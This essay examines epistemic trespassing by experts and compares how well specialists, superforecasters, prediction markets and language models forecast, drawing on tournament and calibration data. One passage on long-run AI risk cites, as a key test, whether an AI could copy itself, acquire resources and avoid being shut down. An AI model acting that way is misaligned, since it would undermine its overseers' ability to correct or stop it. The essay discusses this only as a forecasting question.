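Experts can still reasonably write about other fields, since almost every important question involves several. Ballantyne examines when they are entitled to do so with confidence. He uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. When medical researchers found no benefit, Pauling accused them of careless science and fraud.

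Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret it. Some questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from at least two fields. One example is whether the US government will take control of the leading AI companies by 2030. An AI researcher who answers this confidently and then realizes that political scientists have relevant evidence should become less confident, even before finding out what the evidence is. Ballantyne calls people who judge questions outside their expertise "trespassers", but allows exceptions for those with a good defence, and considers three possible defences.

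One defense of judging questions outside your own field is that the other field has nothing useful to offer. An astronomer can ignore astrology on these grounds, and an AI researcher might dismiss political science the same way because many of the experts in Tetlock's study predicted political events badly. Ballantyne replies that people are quick to dismiss fields they don't know, and that finding out whether a field is worthless takes considerable work. Also, if political specialists can't predict what governments will do, that is a reason to doubt that anyone can, including the AI researcher.

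Another defence is that the expert's own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne thinks this is rare, because it would be odd for informed people to keep arguing if the evidence were conclusive. Trends in computing power could conceivably settle whether a company can train a certain model by 2028, but not what a president will do about it.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the expert's skills transfer. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion have that scientists lack. People who write about AI strategy could similarly point to their skill in statistics or in reasoning under uncertainty.

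Ballantyne has two main objections. First, skills aren't evidence, so even a brilliant reasoner has to learn the facts. General advice such as "consider the other side" is little help to someone who doesn't know what the other side would say. Second, a skill may not transfer if the task changes even slightly, so the trespasser needs a track record in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to be able to play it, it is reasonable to ask for a demonstration.

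The demand for a track record seems right, but it could also count forecasts made in other fields. If someone has made good forecasts in several fields that were new to them, that is relevant evidence about their forecasts in the next one. Some skills also clearly transfer. titotal's experience of computational modelling was enough to find the fault in the *AI 2027* growth curve, because the evidence was in the public code.

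Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that more trespassers can use this defence than philosophers have recognized, but that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking specialists' opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously. An outsider who meets this condition can still disagree with the specialists, but will know which points they consider settled and which they still debate.

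Ballantyne says trespassers can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. They can also investigate a question without holding a confident view about it, or work with someone from the other field who will test their answers. The *AI 2027* team did something like the last of these by collecting comments from more than 100 people. How much this helped depends on how many of them knew about espionage or Chinese politics, and on whether the team changed the scenario in response to their objections. Ballantyne admits that an outsider may also struggle to tell whether a collaborator's views are typical of the field.

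Experts can also make conditional claims. A political scientist with no view on AI progress can say that if AI becomes decisive in war, Washington will take control of it. Ballantyne counts such a claim as part of the expert's own field. This works because the political scientist relies on political science to link the condition to the outcome and leaves others to judge whether the condition will be met.

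Aschenbrenner's claim about a government project depends on a condition about AI, which he knows well, but the step from that condition to his conclusion is about politics. He therefore hedges the part of the claim where he least needs to. An AI researcher can use Ballantyne's hedge properly by putting the politics in the condition, for example by saying that if the government restricts a company to a certain number of chips, its next model will take a year longer.

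### The reader's side

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassing is an abuse of authority. People believe experts because of their standing, and novices can't easily tell where that standing should end. A trespasser takes advantage of this or fails to guard against it. DiPaolo thinks Ballantyne misidentifies what is wrong with trespassing, because an account that depends on trespassers recognizing what they have done can't explain what is wrong when they never notice.

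On this view, whether a statement is wrong to make can depend on who makes it. An engineer who holds forth about politics at a family dinner does no harm, because nobody believes the claims on account of the engineering. But it can be wrong for a famous AI researcher to predict a Chinese attack in an essay that opens with a list of correct predictions about AI, because the researcher can expect readers to carry their trust from one subject to the other. DiPaolo's account fits the experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which people who shared a source's politics overrated its skill at classifying shapes.

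DiPaolo's account doesn't replace Ballantyne's, however. A researcher who becomes certain about Beijing and tells nobody hasn't abused any authority but may still be badly calibrated. Anyone who wants accurate beliefs needs Ballantyne's warning, and anyone about to publish also needs DiPaolo's.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, a 2022 article about courtrooms, argues that expert witnesses who comment on another field still trespass even if they add that they aren't speaking as an expert. That standard is reasonable for witnesses, since courts call them for a particular expertise, but it would be harsh for essayists because it would rule out most writing about the future. Still, it suggests that one general caveat at the start of a long scenario gives readers little protection by the time they reach its political claims.

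### Neighbours and borders

In Ballantyne's metaphor, fields have borders and owners. Watson (2022) argues in *Epistemic neighbors* that many fields overlap or lie inside one another, so competence in one brings some competence in the other. Watson, a clinical ethicist, gives the example of a haematologist in charge of a patient's care. An oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the haematologist rejects it because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive it. The haematologist is right to overrule a cancer specialist about cancer treatment because both doctors understand how a patient's problems fit together.

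Watson calls this kind of crossing "epistemic neighborliness" and thinks it is much more common than trespassing. An expert's authority in a neighbouring field depends on how much the two fields overlap on the particular problem. A lawyer who helped write a hospital's policy on brain death can speak with authority about its legal definition, but would be trespassing by recommending a dose of painkiller.

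Expertise carries over where fields overlap, so it is more useful to look at which questions two fields share than to draw a single border around "AI" or "economics". AI researchers and economists overlap on which tasks a model can do and what would hold back a firm that used it, so each can catch the other's mistakes about automation. A researcher can correct an economist who assumes that models will stay as they were two years ago, and an economist can correct a researcher who assumes that a tenfold cut in the cost of software will produce a tenfold rise in national income. Disputes about who may speak on jobs often ignore this overlap. AI research and the study of Chinese politics overlap much less, mainly on questions such as how many chips a Chinese company would need to catch up.

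It is hard to decide who should judge whether two fields overlap, because specialists may define their field in a way that excludes critics and outsiders may define it in a way that includes themselves. Watson suggests that novices consult a "council of trust", a group of experts from several fields close to the question who are free to disagree with one another. In 1999, for example, a worried parent could have asked a medical researcher and an immunologist about Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. They could have replied that it was a single study and that Wakefield was a gastroenterologist, not an expert on vaccines.

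Watson acknowledges that people may choose a council that shares their biases. A reader who expects an arms race with China can easily find a historian, a retired general and an AI executive who all expect one too. Councils also help little with new problems. Early in the Covid pandemic, virologists knew a lot about viruses but did not yet know how this one spread or how well masks worked.

### Questions with no expert

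AI strategy questions span several fields, and some of the events they concern have no close precedent. Nobody is an expert in all of machine learning, macroeconomics, military affairs and Chinese politics, so if confidence required expertise in every relevant field, nobody could be confident about a whole scenario like *AI 2027*. Ballantyne would more or less accept this. He would let the scenario's writers present it as an investigation and be confident about the links they know well, but he would want them to be much less confident about the rest unless specialists had tested it.

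Watson would let them go further where the fields overlap. They could speak with some authority about how chip controls would affect Chinese training runs and how a thief could copy a model's files, but with much less about whether the Chinese leadership would order the theft. DiPaolo would care most that readers could tell these claims apart, and that nobody offered the AI forecasts as a reason to believe the claims about the Chinese leadership.

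All three positions allow that political specialists can be overconfident too. A scholar of Chinese politics has the advantage over an AI researcher of knowing the institutions and the precedents. But the scholar has had no feedback on how those institutions respond to superintelligence, because none has existed. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the scholar's intuition about that response deserves little trust, though more than the AI researcher's. It would be a mistake for the researcher to defer completely, or for the scholar to assume that their expertise covers the subject.

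Expertise may also fail to carry over from factual claims to recommendations. Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve typically cannot judge whether a lockdown would do more good than harm. Likewise, an AI researcher may be the best person to ask how dangerous a model is, but a decision to restrict it also depends on the drawbacks of the restriction, whether rivals would comply and how much risk the public should accept.

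## Do specialists or generalists forecast better?

Forecasting tournaments directly test whether specialists deserve extra trust on their own subject. On questions that resolve within about three years, specialists and skilled generalists have done about equally well overall. Specialists have done somewhat better on AI progress, though most of them still underestimated it.

### Experts on and off their subject

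Philip Tetlock began studying experts in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts answered questions about regions they specialised in and regions they didn't.

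Specialists were barely more accurate than experts from other fields, and both did little better than someone who gave each answer the same probability. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Both groups easily beat a sample of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but more of it seemed to add very little. Crude rules that projected recent trends forward were more accurate than the experts.

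Eclectic thinkers, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better overall than "hedgehogs", who stuck to one big idea. Expertise made some people worse at forecasting. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-range predictions about their own specialty, presumably because they knew enough to explain away anything that didn't fit. A writer who predicts the next decade of politics from a single trend in computing runs some risk of making the same mistake.

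Tetlock's outsiders were all experts in some field, and at the time nobody had identified people who were good at forecasting in general. He looked for such people in his next large study.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers as the Good Judgment Project. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of this tournament. They stayed accurate in later years, which suggests luck wasn't the main reason for their success.

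According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a middling participant did about as well as someone who is 80% sure of every claim and right 80% of the time. The best superforecasters did about as well as someone who is 93% sure and right 93% of the time. In the usual modern form of the Brier score, those records score about 0.16 and 0.07.

Superforecasters answered questions such as "Will country X enter a recession in the next year?", which organisers worded carefully so that everyone would later agree on the answer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that real decisions are much messier. The evidence of superforecasters' skill therefore covers well-defined events over months, mostly in politics and economics.

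Superforecasters alone did not achieve the 30% margin by which they are often said to beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review of the studies the pair could find, explains that the figure comes from 139 questions on which researchers compared the analysts' internal prediction market with about 20 ways of combining the project's forecasts. The best of the 20 won by roughly 30%, but it used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It also weighted people by past accuracy and other factors, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. When the volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

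The analysts may not have been specialists on the questions they answered, either. One commenter on the review points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The comparison is better evidence about how to combine forecasts than about whether generalists beat specialists.

Technicalities and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. The best one found that health professionals and trained forecasters performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of that study is the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. They also suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in a complex field such as machine learning. A few months later, a new tournament began to test this.

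### Covid, social change and cancer research

Studies of other fields have had mixed results. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions in April 2020 about Covid's toll by the end of the year. For each prediction, people gave a range they thought was 75% likely to contain the right answer. Calibrated ranges would have contained the right answer for three of the four predictions on average, but the experts' ranges did so for only 1.8. The experts badly underestimated the pandemic, but they were still more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even when compared with only its most numerate quarter.

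*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reported two tournaments that started in 2020. Teams of social scientists, 86 in the first and 120 in the second, made monthly forecasts of measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of ordinary people. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, came from several disciplines, used simple models and started from past data. Social science expertise apparently helps mainly when it is specific to the topic being forecast.

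Cancer researchers, by contrast, were overconfident about a set of replications in their own field. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked them about the first six experiments in a large replication project. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would produce a statistically significant result, as the original had. None of the five replications with results did. Forecasting 75% for all five would give a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% (lower is better). Researchers with stronger publication records were more accurate, but those with more expertise on the specific topic were less so.

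Five experiments are very few, but the contrast fits Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback. The successful social scientists had years of data on what they were forecasting. Cancer researchers had read about many successes but seen few systematic attempts to repeat them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful comparison for AI strategy is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then joined mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers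 offered prizes for accuracy, to be paid once the answers were known.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary gives no separate score for experts on questions outside their field, but the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. If experts outside their field were one of those groups, they can't have been far behind. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

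The groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
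| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. That is a real advantage, although even the experts thought each one less likely than not. The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, would have done well on all four.

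Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

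A rule such as "expect more from new technology" would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts even worse. The forecasting record in one domain can justify a correction only in that domain. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) adjusts experts' forecasts of political events for a tendency to pessimism, but that tendency doesn't justify the same adjustment to forecasts of benchmark scores.

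In both domains, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of language models. The available results can't separate these explanations, and a couple of climate questions are too few to show that experts are generally too optimistic.

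Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did at least as well as individual participants. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and none that it beat extending the trend. Tetlock's experts had done worse than similar rules two decades earlier.

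The simple methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a devastating weapon. These methods are hard to beat when little changes, but neither can anticipate an event like the arms race in *AI 2027*. Their success is a reason to start from the trend and to ask for good evidence before predicting a break from it, but it doesn't show how likely a break is.

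### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected new forecasts about AI since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. Differences among the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant.

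That last finding counts against the idea that the computer scientists have special foresight about AI. But it doesn't show that all the groups are equally accurate, since people can agree and all be wrong, as happened on several questions.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030; public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest tasks AI completes with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
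| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or greatly helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |

Most of these outcomes come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The task-length figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on the panel's eighth round. Panellists made the task-length forecast in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. Before the round closed, a new model raised the record most of the way to the level they expected at the end of the year.

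Todd, a panel member, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. His scoring is unofficial and uses questions he chose. He also has some stake in the result, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he reports his own misses, including a forecast that the FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, when it had already reached 40% a year earlier.

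His 32% was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Yet the volunteers in the survey that Epoch AI analysed had predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly. They had chosen to answer a survey about benchmarks, while LEAP recruits people policymakers would be likely to consult. Following a subject closely may matter more than being eminent in it, though the evidence here comes from a single benchmark.

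Specialists can also be badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its solution less than two years later. Todd, who had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, thinks he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

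Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. So the same people were far too cautious about mathematics but roughly right about the economy, as far as anyone can tell from such a short period.

Superforecasters have since changed their forecasts more than the experts have. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating among people who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. If generalists start out knowing less about AI but respond to new evidence more readily, their disadvantage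 may be temporary. It is too early to know whether the superforecasters' new forecasts are more accurate.

### Claims that resolve in decades

Every scored forecast from the 2022 tournament covered three years or less, but the participants disagreed most about much later events. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. He cautions that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so both figures could be far off.

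The people who did best on the first 38 questions don't agree about the long-run risks. Correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that accuracy and these beliefs are unrelated, because participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions measure those differences poorly. Still, nobody can yet use the short-run scores to decide between 6% and 1%.

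In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study to find out what the disagreement was about. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It found the worried experts through the study's funder and the effective altruism movement, so they don't represent AI specialists in general. The groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

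The groups largely agreed about AI's capabilities. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the worried group. They disagreed about how fast AI would move far beyond human ability, what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. As with Carlsmith's premises, a better record on benchmarks would settle few of those questions.

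Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk roughly tenfold, to 1%.

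The worried experts also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. The sceptics' approach has a good record on questions where little changes within a year or two, but people who expected AI to stay much the same have forecast badly since 2022. Neither record covers arguments that run from AI capabilities through institutions to the end of the century.

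Some long-range questions may never get a clear answer. LEAP asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that human-level AI exists. That question can be resolved, but the answer depends on what experts will say, which isn't quite the same as what will be true, and panellists can confuse the two. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal analysed an error in how the institute had framed a question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

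AI forecasting systems are now extreme generalists, and they face the same limits. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, although the latest human forecasts were from 2024. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. He starts with conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI strategy arguments consist largely of such conditional claims, often over much longer periods.

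The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that human-level AI exists. University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a longer study in which experts, superforecasters and ordinary people forecast health, war, the economy and the climate one, two and twenty years ahead. The first twenty-year forecasts, made in 2022, will resolve in 2042.

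## How much does calibration vary with subject and time horizon?

Too few of the 2022 tournament's questions have resolved to measure calibration by subject, but prediction markets have resolved hundreds of thousands of questions. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. Researchers can check how often contracts at that price pay out in politics, sport or weather, and whether that rate changes as the event gets closer.

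The usual method is logistic recalibration, which fits the equation

log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the forecast and q is how often claims with that forecast come true. Dividing a probability by its complement gives the odds, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and the equation compares the logarithms of the odds. The intercept a moves every forecast up or down. The calibration slope b stretches forecasts away from 50% or pulls them towards it. With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope above 1 means the forecasts were too timid, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

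When a is zero, correcting a forecast means raising its odds to the power of the slope, b. A forecast of 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1. With a slope of 1.83, the odds become about 4.7 to 1, or about 83%. With a slope of 0.69, they become 1.8 to 1, or 64%. The correction works in both directions from 50%, so a timid forecaster with a slope of 1.83 should also lower a forecast of 30% to about 17%.

### Timid about politics, bold about tomorrow's weather

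Le applied this method to Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. The revised paper uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
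| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at eight of the nine horizons Le measured. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a probability of about 83%, ignoring the intercept, which averaged close to zero in politics. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before the outcome but too close to 50% before that. A check that doesn't assume the equation gave similar results. Contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

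Le suggests that weather traders overreact when a forecast predicts a storm. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) provides independent evidence of the overconfidence, though not of its cause. It covers 2,189 markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the temperature peaked, outcomes priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 cents too expensive. Two days before the peak, outcomes priced under 10 cents were too expensive by only about 1 cent. In July, which the researchers had set aside as a test, betting against the favourites in the last 12 hours would have returned about 51% after fees. But that estimate comes from 184 trades, has a 95% range of roughly 2% to 103%, and ignores the difficulty of buying at those prices.

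The number of trades makes Le's slopes look more precise than they are. All trades on one event depend on the same result, and Kalshi's millions of political trades come from only about 850 events. After adjusting for this, Le estimates that about half the raw variation in slopes may be noise. Political prices still stand out as too close to 50%, and weather and entertainment still have lower slopes than average, but the differences between sports, crypto and finance disappear. The adjustment may not go far enough, since one national swing can decide many separate election contracts. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45 against 1.06 for both sports and crypto, but much of that trading concerned the same elections.

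Political prices were still the most informative. On Kalshi they had the worst calibration of the six subjects but the best average Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports, because they distinguished events that happened from those that didn't well enough to outweigh their underconfidence. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, also found that political prices were more informative than sports prices. Its skill score, which measures improvement over a simple baseline, was 0.565 for politics and 0.264 for sports. The overall slope was 1.112, meaning prices were too close to 50%, and this bias was larger at longer horizons. When the thesis accounted for related markets resolving together, the main result held, but the bias was no longer statistically significant at two of the horizons.

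The way researchers count related contracts can reverse a result. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades for the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are too expensive and likely ones too cheap. This bias corresponds to a calibration slope above 1. Bets on contracts priced under 10 cents lost 6.3% on average if every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% if contracts on the same event, such as all the candidates in one election, counted as one.

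In politics, cheap bets lost 16% when each contract counted equally and 46% when each dollar did. In sports, the bias didn't appear. In weather, cheap bets lost 25% when weighted by contract but gained 25% when weighted by dollar. Anyone scoring an author's record on AI also has to choose how to weight forecasts when several depend on one trend.

### Why a market's timidity is no licence for an author

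These results count against a simple rule that people should be less confident whenever they move from AI questions to political ones. If a political market gives an event an 80% chance a week ahead, the better estimate may well be higher. But a market price combines many people's judgments and money, and it can be too close to 50% even if no individual trader is underconfident.

Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that makes an event 70% likely. Someone with both pieces of evidence should be about 84% sure, because the odds multiply, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. Market prices may be too close to 50% partly for this reason, although they aren't simple averages. Le suggests instead that traders with strong and opposing political convictions keep prices near the middle.

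Neither explanation applies to an author who has already put all their evidence into one number. Tetlock's experts forecast politics individually and were often overconfident. Applying the market's slope of 1.83 to a pundit's 90% forecast would raise it to 98%, which is probably the wrong direction.

Political markets also cover many elections, which happen on a known date. Le found slopes of 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the US Electoral College, but 0.54 to 1.64 for those on the Trump administration. Forecasts of what a government will do with AI companies seem more like the Trump administration contracts, where prices were sometimes too close to 50% and sometimes too extreme.

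The Metaculus study by Hoga and Lehmann, which compared 775 fixed-date questions with 798 open-ended ones, gives another reason for caution. For events that happened 70% of the time, the typical forecast was about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on open-ended ones. For events that happened 30% of the time, the typical forecasts were 33% and 36%, respectively.

Suppose a crowd gives 36% to the open-ended claim that the US government will take control of the leading AI companies by 2030. Both the Metaculus result and the slope for political markets suggest that the true probability is lower. If the crowd gives 79% instead, the two corrections point in opposite directions. The Metaculus correction probably deserves more weight because it comes from questions of the same form, though most of them had shorter horizons.

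### Language models by subject

There is less evidence about how calibration varies by subject for language models than for markets. Samples within each subject are small, and results go out of date in months.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Eleven of the 12 had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate overall, scored 0.120 on politics, 0.135 on economics, 0.092 on health and 0.189 on the environment. Only 31 questions were about health, and the political questions may have been easier. Lu notes that many economic questions split a number such as inflation into several ranges, which may have confused the models. Lu extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to match top forecasters before May 2027. The Forecasting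 Research Institute reported that they had probably done so by July 2026.

Other studies give different results on which subjects are hard for models. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 were worse on entertainment and technology. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 Kalshi questions, but some categories had only one to four, far too few to measure calibration. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' football forecasts. The models' favoured result was right 73% of the time when they were most confident and 50% of the time when they were least confident.

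Methods for improving forecasts also work better in some subjects than in others. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), combining forecasts from pairs of weaker models improved calibration more reliably in finance than in politics.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained models to judge scientific hypotheses and then tested them on a field left out of the training. Calibration carried over to the new field, where the models still used a sensible range of probabilities. Discrimination didn't carry over, because the models no longer had the knowledge needed to tell which hypotheses were more likely. A careful AI researcher who starts forecasting Chinese politics could have a similar problem, since knowing how often to say 60% doesn't help much with deciding which claims deserve it.

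Longer horizons are hard for models too. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested about 30 models on 4,655 yes-or-no questions in simulated worlds, where nobody has to wait years for an answer. The models were less accurate on questions about the more distant future, but this result doesn't show whether they were also less well calibrated.

### Forecasts made in 1967

Few forecasts over several decades come with probabilities, so scoring them takes more judgment. The best-known example is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?"

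About 45% of the 100 forecasts proved accurate, but accuracy varied widely by field. Albright reports that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, and 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, defence and aerospace. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The gap between 80% and 50% is large, though the percentages are rough because each field had only about 11 forecasts on average.

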